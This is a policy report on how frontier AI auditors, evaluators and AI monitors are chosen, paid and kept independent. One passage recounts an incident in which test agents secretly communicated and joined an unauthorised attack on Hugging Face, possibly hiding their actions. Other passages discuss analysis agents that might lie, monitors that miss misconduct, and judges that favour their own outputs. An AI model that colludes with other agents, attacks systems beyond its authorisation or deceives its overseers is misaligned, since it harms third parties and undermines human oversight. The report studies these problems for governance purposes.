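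For other auditors, the agency can investigate a complaint and remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, recommends that bodies overseeing AI assurance publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. AB 1405 requires the agency to keep misconduct reports and to share them with other agencies when enforcement requires it, but does not require it to publish its decisions.

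The law does not limit repeat engagements or the client's power to dismiss an auditor. The audit report goes to the client, with no general duty to send it to the state. Auditors must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years, so someone investigating a complaint could recheck the reasoning. That may be impossible in Illinois if the developer has forbidden copies.

### Which version of SB 813 became law

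Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, the same day as AB 1405. Descriptions of the bill conflict because legislators rewrote it several times. *SB 813* (2026), an entry on the bill tracker GovBuddy, summarises it as creating a new AI commission, but the chaptered text reproduced there contains no commission. An essay by LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, described the bill as having failed. The version LawAI had in mind did fail, but a rewritten version became law.

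In an early version of SB 813, the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version gave the Attorney General's role to the commission and dropped this presumption. The final version gives that role to the Government Operations Agency.

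By January 2028, the agency must set criteria for designating some AI auditors as independent verification organizations, or IVOs. An IVO must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The developer it assesses can pay it at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the IVO manages its conflicts of interest, is independent of the developer in its operations and management, and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control.

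These last criteria allow for promises, since the law mentions "contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies" as ways to protect independence. A contract could, for example, stop a developer from dismissing the IVO during an assessment, though the law does not require that particular promise.

Developers don't have to hire an IVO under the bill, which Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls a voluntary framework. But if someone sues over harm from a developer's model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This gives the developer a reason to hire an IVO, and to prefer one likely to write a favourable report.

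The agency can write procedures to suspend or end an IVO's designation for reasons that include conflicts of interest. It must also convene working groups on the standards and criteria, and these groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but they would help set the terms on which the state approves their employers' overseers.

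### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal, H.R. 9925, goes further than any of the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows the bill pending in committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire a compliance auditor each year under terms copied almost word for word from Illinois, including the bans on financial interests and results-based pay. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO.

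The IVO would have the broader task of judging whether the developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it. An IVO could therefore report that a threshold for dangerous capabilities is too high, which an Illinois auditor has no clear duty to do. The bill defines adequacy by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test leaves a great deal to the IVO's judgement, and the experiments on accountants and expert witnesses found bias towards the client in matters of judgement.

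A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs and write their conflict-of-interest rules within 180 days. Applicants would have to show independence from "the artificial intelligence industry", a broader requirement than independence from one client. Read strictly, it might exclude a firm that earns most of its income by advising AI companies, even if the firm had never worked for the company it wanted to assess.

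That strictness could also delay the scheme, because the duty to retain an IVO begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed one with the capacity to take on work. If nearly every competent applicant has ties to the industry, officials would have to relax the rule, or the duty would not take effect. Franken's rating board depended on officials in a similar way. The law allowed the SEC to decline to create the board, and the SEC never created it. The FRONTIER Act does set a firmer deadline for writing rules.

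Once appointed, an IVO would have stronger protection than most of the overseers described so far:

- It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.
- It would have to describe any material limits on its access.
- The government could demand the unredacted report and the supporting materials.
- The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which amounts to a backcheck.
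- If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Simultaneous reporting prevents the developer from seeing the finished report first, though the bill does not mention drafts. The value of the backcheck depends on who performs it. The Under Secretary could order the developer to obtain the extra assessment or order a licensed IVO to prepare one, but the bill does not require a different IVO from the one under review.

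The developer would still select its IVO. The bill contains no rule on dismissing an IVO, no limit on repeat engagements and no cooling-off period. Its ban on results-based pay would apply to compliance auditors but not to IVOs. For IVOs, the bill leaves all such matters to the Under Secretary's regulations, which could fill most of the gaps. The regulations might also allow the Under Secretary to require rotation or to make developers choose from a shortlist, but the bill does not say so.

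A developer that broke the audit or IVO rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over frontier AI's catastrophic risks, according to a summary by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Illinois's Act lets a developer comply by meeting federal requirements that the state has designated as equivalent, and those must include independent audits.

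### Connecticut and the White House accord

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a multi-year pilot in Connecticut, created by a law passed in spring 2026, in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification by an IVO would help a company defend itself in court but would not shield it completely.

A list of five IVOs gives the state few organizations to supervise, but companies can still shop for a lenient one. Suppose each of the five has an independent 20% chance of being lenient. A company assigned an IVO at random would have a 20% chance of getting a lenient one, while a company that could identify the lenient ones and choose freely would have a 67% chance, because that is the probability that at least one of the five is lenient.

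The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord resembles a company's promise to prosecutors about a corporate monitor, but prosecutors can reject the proposed monitor and, while the settlement lasts, revive the criminal case. No court can enforce the accord, though a company that hired a friendly auditor, or none, would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

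### Who selects, pays, approves and removes

| | Selects | Pays | Approves | Can remove from the list | Main design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois yearly auditor | Developer | Developer | Nobody | No list | Categorical disqualification |
| California registered auditor (AB 1405) | Client | Client | Nobody; the agency only registers | State agency, but accountants go to their own board | Categorical disqualification, with a general standard |
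| California IVO (SB 813) | Developer, if it wants one | Developer | State agency | State agency | Roster; the firm picks |
| FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | Developer | Developer | Nobody | No list | Categorical disqualification |
| FRONTIER Act IVO | Developer | Developer, in practice | Under Secretary | Under Secretary | Roster; the firm picks |

Connecticut's pilot is also a roster. These laws make little use of undertakings. The closest thing to one is the signed statement that a FRONTIER Act IVO is free from conflicts, but that is submitted with each report, after the work is done, whereas a corporate monitor has to make such a statement before being appointed.

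None of these schemes uses a lottery or lets an authority choose the overseer or veto a particular appointment. The FTC has such a veto over Facebook's assessor, and the FCA has one over a bank's skilled person. A licensed IVO could accept any developer as a client unless a conflict rule prevented it. Approving the list lets an authority screen auditors for competence, but gives it much less influence over why a developer picks one rather than another.

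### The argument for insurance instead

LawAI's essay objects that when developers select and pay the organizations that certify them, as in the IVO model, an IVO that sets high standards may lose business to one that doesn't. LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have to assess a developer's risks to price its policy, and it would risk its own capital on that assessment.

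The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, and could still threaten not to renew, but an insurer that gave in to the threat would lose money on average. An insurer that overlooks a danger collects too small a premium and then has to pay the claims, whereas an IVO that overlooks one keeps its fee. For example, if a policy covers $1 billion of losses and the yearly chance of a claim is 2%, the insurer expects to pay out $20 million a year. If it pretends the chance is 1% to win the client, it will charge about $10 million a year too little.

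An insurer can also offer a discount for better safeguards, which gives the developer a direct reason to adopt them before anything goes wrong. The government doesn't have to decide in advance which safeguards work.

An insurance mandate would need its own conflict rules. Large companies sometimes insure themselves through a "captive", an insurer they own. A developer with a captive would be assessing itself again, so an effective mandate would have to exclude captives or at least require outside insurers to take a large share of the risk.

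### What supporters of IVOs reply

Fathom, the nonprofit most closely associated with IVOs, has written model legislation for them. Its central reply is that a licence makes an IVO answerable to more than its client. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in a Fathom statement that verifiers should compete and be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that the IVO model separates the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard. Under such a scheme, developers could not write the tests they have to pass, which they largely can in Illinois.

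Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an independent verification organisation (IVO) if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Officials could reach that finding after an extra assessment, without waiting for a disaster. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to document the problems they find.

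How much this would deter leniency depends on how often officials check and on the size of the market. The largest accounting firms have hundreds of clients, but the bill's thresholds would probably make only a handful of developers hire an IVO. If six developers shared three IVOs equally, each IVO would have two clients and would lose half its income from this work if one left. The threat of losing its licence would have to outweigh the threat of losing that income.

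Supporters also expect competition to improve IVOs' methods faster than legislation could. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal to date and praises it for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law so that practice can change. This is a strong argument against fixed tests, which might be obsolete within a year, but a weaker one for letting developers choose their IVOs. Credit rating agencies also competed for issuers' business, and their ratings got worse as competition grew. An authority could license several competing IVOs and still assign them to developers by lot, giving more work to the most accurate.

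In an opinion article in Fortune (2026), Freedman and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar who developed the idea of licensed private regulators, compare the proposal to established safeguards. They note that a public company does not decide whether its own accounts deserve a clean audit, and a drug company does not make the final judgment on its own trials. The drug comparison supports a government decision-maker more than an IVO. The comparison with company audits is closer, but those audits share a weakness with the proposal, since public companies also hire and pay their auditors.

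*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom staff member, contrasts audits of whether a developer kept its commitments with an independent "crash test" of the product. This distinction also helps Fathom's case, because a product test is easier to repeat than a governance review. A second IVO could therefore check the first one's result, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would only partly achieve this, since its IVOs would assess a developer's framework, governance and safeguards, and would propose their own methods for doing so.

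The two camps differ most on liability. The FRONTIER Act would make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations might accept a job in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But immunity removes most of the financial penalty for careless work, which LawAI wants insurance to create.

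### Where insurance runs out

Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to measure and small enough to pay, and an AI catastrophe would be neither. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurers lack data on the frequency and size of AI losses and proposes a federal incident database to supply it. Meanwhile, insurers have begun adding AI exclusions to their policies.

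Even with good data, an insurer would learn slowly from its own results. If a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance each year, an insurer that charges half the right price still has a 99% chance of going ten years without a claim. Its managers could collect bonuses for a decade before anyone noticed the mistake. Rating agencies that gave AAA ratings too freely benefited from a similar delay.

A larger problem is that the policy limit weakens the insurer's incentive to require safeguards. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, so the expected loss to society is $100 million a year. An insurer that covers only the first $1 billion expects to pay $1 million a year. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and halves the risk would save society $50 million a year but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason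 to insist on it. With a limit of $50 billion, the insurer would save $25 million a year and might well insist, but few if any insurers could pay a claim of that size.

A fault in one widely used model might also harm thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas house fires in different cities rarely coincide. CSIS expects that the private market could not absorb simultaneous losses on this scale. It suggests that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits and shares liability for nuclear accidents. A backstop would make insurance easier to sell, but private insurers would have no money at stake in the losses the government had agreed to bear, which are the ones that most need a careful overseer.

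AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors would buy a bond, a separate legal entity would hold their money in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a regular return. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, investors could lose the money they put in. Because that money is set aside in advance, payment would not depend on an insurer staying solvent through the disaster. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a developer's licence. However, the bonds would need a precise definition of a catastrophe, and a dangerous near miss might not meet it.

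Insurance and independent verification can work together. CSIS recommends licensing independent verification organizations (IVOs) alongside its insurance proposals. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI who now runs a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, thinks business customers, insurers and investors could press developers to hire independent auditors, according to Fortune (2026). His nonprofit has a stake in how such a market develops because its funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company.

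If an insurer required an audit but let the developer arrange it, the auditor would still depend on the developer to renew its contract. An auditor hired by the insurer would instead work for a client that loses money when a fault goes unnoticed. The accountants in the opening section's experiment were stricter when they imagined working for an outside investor, and an insurer's auditor might be stricter for the same reason. But the auditor would report to the insurer, and the public would see the findings only if a law required their publication.

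## Evaluators that AI developers invite in

Illinois will not require audits of frontier AI developers until 2028. For now, most outside evaluators test frontier models at a developer's invitation, on terms the two negotiate privately. The developer starts with all five powers that a firm usually has over its auditor, except that some evaluators refuse its money.

### How the invitations work

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do on their own, took part in early tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should call this work an audit. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, METR had no right to publish its findings, and nobody had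 formally agreed that those findings would affect a release.

The number of outside testers has grown since then. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI lists five organizations it worked with on outside tests, including tests of its o3 model: the US and UK governments' AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Apollo studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.

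Even government institutes need a developer's invitation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. CAISI, the US institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. Combined with another kind of attack, the flaws let an intruder take over a session about half the time. Invited evaluators can therefore find serious faults, but in this case OpenAI announced them itself, in a post promoting the partnership.

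### Who pays and who controls the report

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers give it free access and usage credits. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A developer that disliked a report would have no fees to withhold, but it could refuse access next time, and METR cannot study unreleased models without access.

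The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also needs developers' consent to test a model before release, although taxpayers fund it and it has no clients to lose. A government may also have reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies, such as attracting investment.

Apollo has closer ties to OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) says OpenAI hired Apollo, and the two have published joint research on how to stop models from scheming. Apollo also promotes a monitoring product called Watcher.

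Commercial evaluators can have the most to lose from displeasing a developer, because developers may also buy their other services. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* notes that Scale's main business is supplying training data, so it could test a model it had helped to train. Developers could also decide whether to share their results with the institute, so they could withhold bad ones.

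Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has an even clearer conflict. Anthropic pays for the work, which Accenture's AI business Faculty leads, and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the two have a joint business.

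| | METR | Apollo Research, at OpenAI | UK AISI | Accenture's Faculty, at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it | Developer | OpenAI | Developer and government agree | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Its own funders; developers give free credits | Hired by OpenAI, according to Infobae | Taxpayers | Anthropic |
| Who grants access | Developer | OpenAI | Developer | Anthropic |
| Who can withdraw it | Developer | OpenAI | Developer | Anthropic |
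| Control over the report | Developer can redact; terms vary | OpenAI can redact confidential material | Depends on the agreement | Narrower publication rights than METR's |

METR has criticised AI developers even though it depends on them for access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report on AI systems that automate AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other things, it found that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on was weak evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic invited METR back, and METR reviewed the next edition that autumn.

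This is encouraging, but METR is only one evaluator, and its funding is unusually secure. It also published seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and safeguards between October 2025 and November 2026, and inspectors in other industries have tended to become more lenient at sites they already knew.

METR's position is stronger when it examines several developers at once, because a company that pulled out would be conspicuous. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had "no editorial control", according to METR's thread about the report (METR, 2026).

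### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit, to examine what the agents had done. The three describe the terms of their work in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

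On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before as a guide to investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had said a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI initially offered two days on its premises.

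OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in their draft reports that the data had gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and provided more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also ended up with more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. If the investigators had been unable to report that their data was incomplete, OpenAI would have had less reason to supply the rest.

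They still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had shut down. They estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the relevant week.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the work. It also limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The private version had over 100, so the investigators paraphrased others. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had redacted anything important without an agreed description, and they wrote that it had not.

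A footnote shows how an invitation can affect a report even if nobody pays for it. The investigators write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders. These concerns affected their judgement while they were drafting and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their main conclusions. METR risked losing future access rather than fees, and other evaluators could have lost access too.

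The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model to analyse the material. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so agents running the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reading. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the unauthorised activity. The investigators caught the analysis agents making errors and thought the agents might present the attackers too charitably. They could not rule out that the agents had lied.

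A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted the company to allow the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The main weakness is that the investigators, unlike the safety board, had no legal right of access, so they had reason to worry about being invited back.

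### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made the same pledge. The two companies have since carried it out differently.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can insist on narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

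Anthropic plans three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest, where evaluators get a narrow task and need approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review, which gives an evaluator at that level a reason to stay agreeable.

OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo and two other research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower:

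- **METR** is looking for misaligned behaviour in one large training run. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader study.
- **Apollo** has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
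- **Goodfire** analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and decides which employees the team can interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other accounts support much of the criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that evaluators have no access to Slack, where employees message each other. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

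Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI are better than those of the early tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

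In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had reduced the scope to part of one model's training. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae reports that neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

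Both companies still choose their evaluators, and they have published far more about access and redactions than about how evaluators can be removed. OpenAI may never need to dismiss an evaluator, because its pilots last weeks or months and it can decline to arrange another. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts and cooling off. These could limit people moving between jobs at OpenAI and its evaluators, but a cooling-off period does not oblige OpenAI to renew an evaluator's contract.

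Evaluators also depend on employees feeling free to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, the firings may make the remaining staff more cautious about speaking to evaluators.

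Developers have good reasons for some restrictions. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Given such security risks, a developer can reasonably keep some secrets off an evaluator's computers. Those risks are a weaker justification for limiting which employees an evaluator may interview on the developer's premises.

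### When a rival does the testing

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind and published its findings that August.

A rival has the expertise and computing power to be an overseer, doesn't need the other company's fees, and may gain customers by exposing a fault. But it could be biased toward either leniency or harshness. A company that expects to swap tests again next year might go easy on its partner in the hope of the same treatment, and both might prefer findings that make new regulation look unnecessary. If it doesn't expect another swap, it has more reason to exaggerate faults.

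Illinois's ban on financial interests between auditor and developer might not exclude a competitor that owns no shares in the developer, but the FRONTIER Act's requirement of independence from the AI industry clearly should exclude one. Assigning testers by lot could reduce the risk that two developers agree to go easy on each other. If four developers took part and each tested another drawn at random, a company usually wouldn't be testing its own tester. Developers would still have to trust competitors with unreleased models, so rival testing is probably more useful as an extra check on published results than as a substitute for an outside audit.

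### Proposals for independence and pooled funding

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed plan for turning these arrangements into a profession. They define four levels of assurance. At level one, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and at level four they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one, recommend that the leading developers reach level two soon, and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

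To protect independence, they would make auditors disclose financial relationships, and would impose cooling-off periods on people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. They would also standardise the terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would have helped at OpenAI, where each of the four evaluators negotiated its own scope and access. But standard terms would not prevent a developer from choosing the auditor it expects to apply them most leniently.

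The paper also proposes accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Accreditation would produce a list of approved auditors, but none of the paper's eight recommended next steps would stop developers from choosing their own auditor. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and other organisations that could gain work from the plan. This is a reason to look closely at which decisions the plan leaves to developers, though few people know the practical problems better than these contributors.

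Plans for pooled funding are less developed. Brundage and colleagues say the field should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and suggest that developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent checks on the quality of audits. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Under either idea, it is still unclear who would pay for routine audits across the industry.

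A simple pool might charge each large developer according to its spending on computing power, then give evaluators multi-year grants. Like Gujarat's central pool, it would work best if evaluators were also assigned to developers, because otherwise developers could still refuse to admit a strict evaluator, however well funded. A donor with shares in one developer shouldn't help decide who examines it or its competitors.

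### Is the field too small for strict rules?

Defenders of looser rules can argue that there are few experienced evaluators. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups. A strict disqualification rule might leave no eligible evaluators, depending on which ties it covers.

A ban on other significant business with the developer would exclude Accenture from evaluating Anthropic. It might also exclude Goodfire from evaluating OpenAI if Goodfire sells its platform there. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. METR and the government institutes could still do evaluations, so the ban looks workable now. Banning direct payment as well would be harder on Apollo and commercial firms unless a pooled fund replaced their fees.

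A ban on anyone who had worked with the developer in the past year would be far more damaging, because it would exclude METR from both companies and Apollo from OpenAI, leaving mostly newcomers. A limit on consecutive terms makes more sense than a ban for prior evaluation work. Former employees could have a cooling-off period that applies only to their old employer. The researchers OpenAI fired could then evaluate Anthropic immediately, whereas an industry-wide rule would waste their experience.

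The number of evaluators needed is also modest. If six developers each hosted two teams of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 72 people. At an assumed $500,000 per person, this would cost $36 million a year, so the money METR raised in six months could fund them for nearly two years. Finding 72 people with the right skills would be harder than paying them. However, more than two dozen organisations contributed authors to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and some of them could train evaluators even if they do not test models themselves.

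The shortage is therefore a good reason to phase in strict rules, but not to exempt commercial partners. It also doesn't explain OpenAI's narrow scopes, since METR had offered to do more than OpenAI agreed to. The shortage is most serious in the evaluation work itself. In the Hugging Face investigation, three people could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts in six days, so an OpenAI model did most of the reading, and no rule about the investigators' financial ties covered that model.

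## AI models that check other models from the same developer

AI companies use models to check other models every day, on a much larger scale than in the Hugging Face investigation. An AI overseer is an AI system that judges, tests or monitors another. It often comes from the same developer as the model it checks, and that developer selects it, writes its instructions and sees its findings first.

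An AI overseer has no fee to lose, so the opening section's calculations about renewals don't apply to it. But the human auditors in that section's experiments favoured their side unintentionally, and an AI overseer could also favour models similar to itself, though for different reasons.

### Grading, reviewing and flagging

The oldest of these jobs is grading, in which a second model scores each of a new model's answers, often thousands of them, or picks the better of two. Researchers call the second model an "LLM (large language model) judge". Developers also use these scores in training, so a judge's errors can affect the next model as well as the test results. In *Intelligence Testing*, an older Asterisk interview, a researcher says Anthropic was early to use its language model for quick text tasks that didn't need perfect reliability, including some of the work of evaluating and training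 models.

Developers have begun using AI to monitor agents at work. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human.

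Mint does not name the models behind these monitors, but people alone could not keep up with the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees build tools to monitor the agents.

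A low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses misconduct. Humans see the cases that the system ranks highest, which tells them little about the ones it passes. Reading 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week would add little, because if one in 10,000 contained serious misconduct, a week's sample would have about a 0.5% chance of including such a transcript. Checking enough transcripts to find such rare cases therefore requires another AI system, and it works only if that system doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitor.

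Developers have practical reasons to use their own models as monitors. A developer can run its own model cheaply, adapt it to the job, and avoid sending transcripts of unreleased products to a competitor. It could also keep those transcripts private by running another company's open-weight model on its own computers. That model may be less capable, though, and a weak monitor could miss more than a biased one.

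### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its August research at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above. It found no work at AL5.

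Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings. It acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Deciding whether a task is AL3 or AL4 takes judgement. Suppose Claude really led 20 tasks out of 100, and the rater wrongly counted six of the other 80 as led by Claude. The rater would report 26%. At the same error rate, it would have reported 7% or 8% in February, when Claude led almost nothing, instead of less than 1%. A constant bias therefore explains little of the rise, provided the same model rated both months in the same way. A bias that affects only borderline tasks could explain more, because there were presumably many more borderline tasks by August.

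Anthropic's interest in the result is mixed. A high figure is good advertising for Claude and supports the case for regulation that Anthropic's chief executive was making that week, while a low figure would have eased fears that AI development is escaping human control.

As a simple test, people or another company's model could rate a random sample of the same records. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic may be able to do this.

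### Do judges prefer their own answers?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) found that when models judged news summaries, those better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Later studies reported similar preferences on other tasks. UK AISI notes that automated graders can also favour longer answers or particular keywords, and advises testing a grader on the specific task before trusting it.

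A good model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better, which weakens the early results. To address this, researchers looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative. But questions that a model answers wrongly are usually also hard for it to judge, so it may choose the wrong answer by mistake rather than because the answer is its own.

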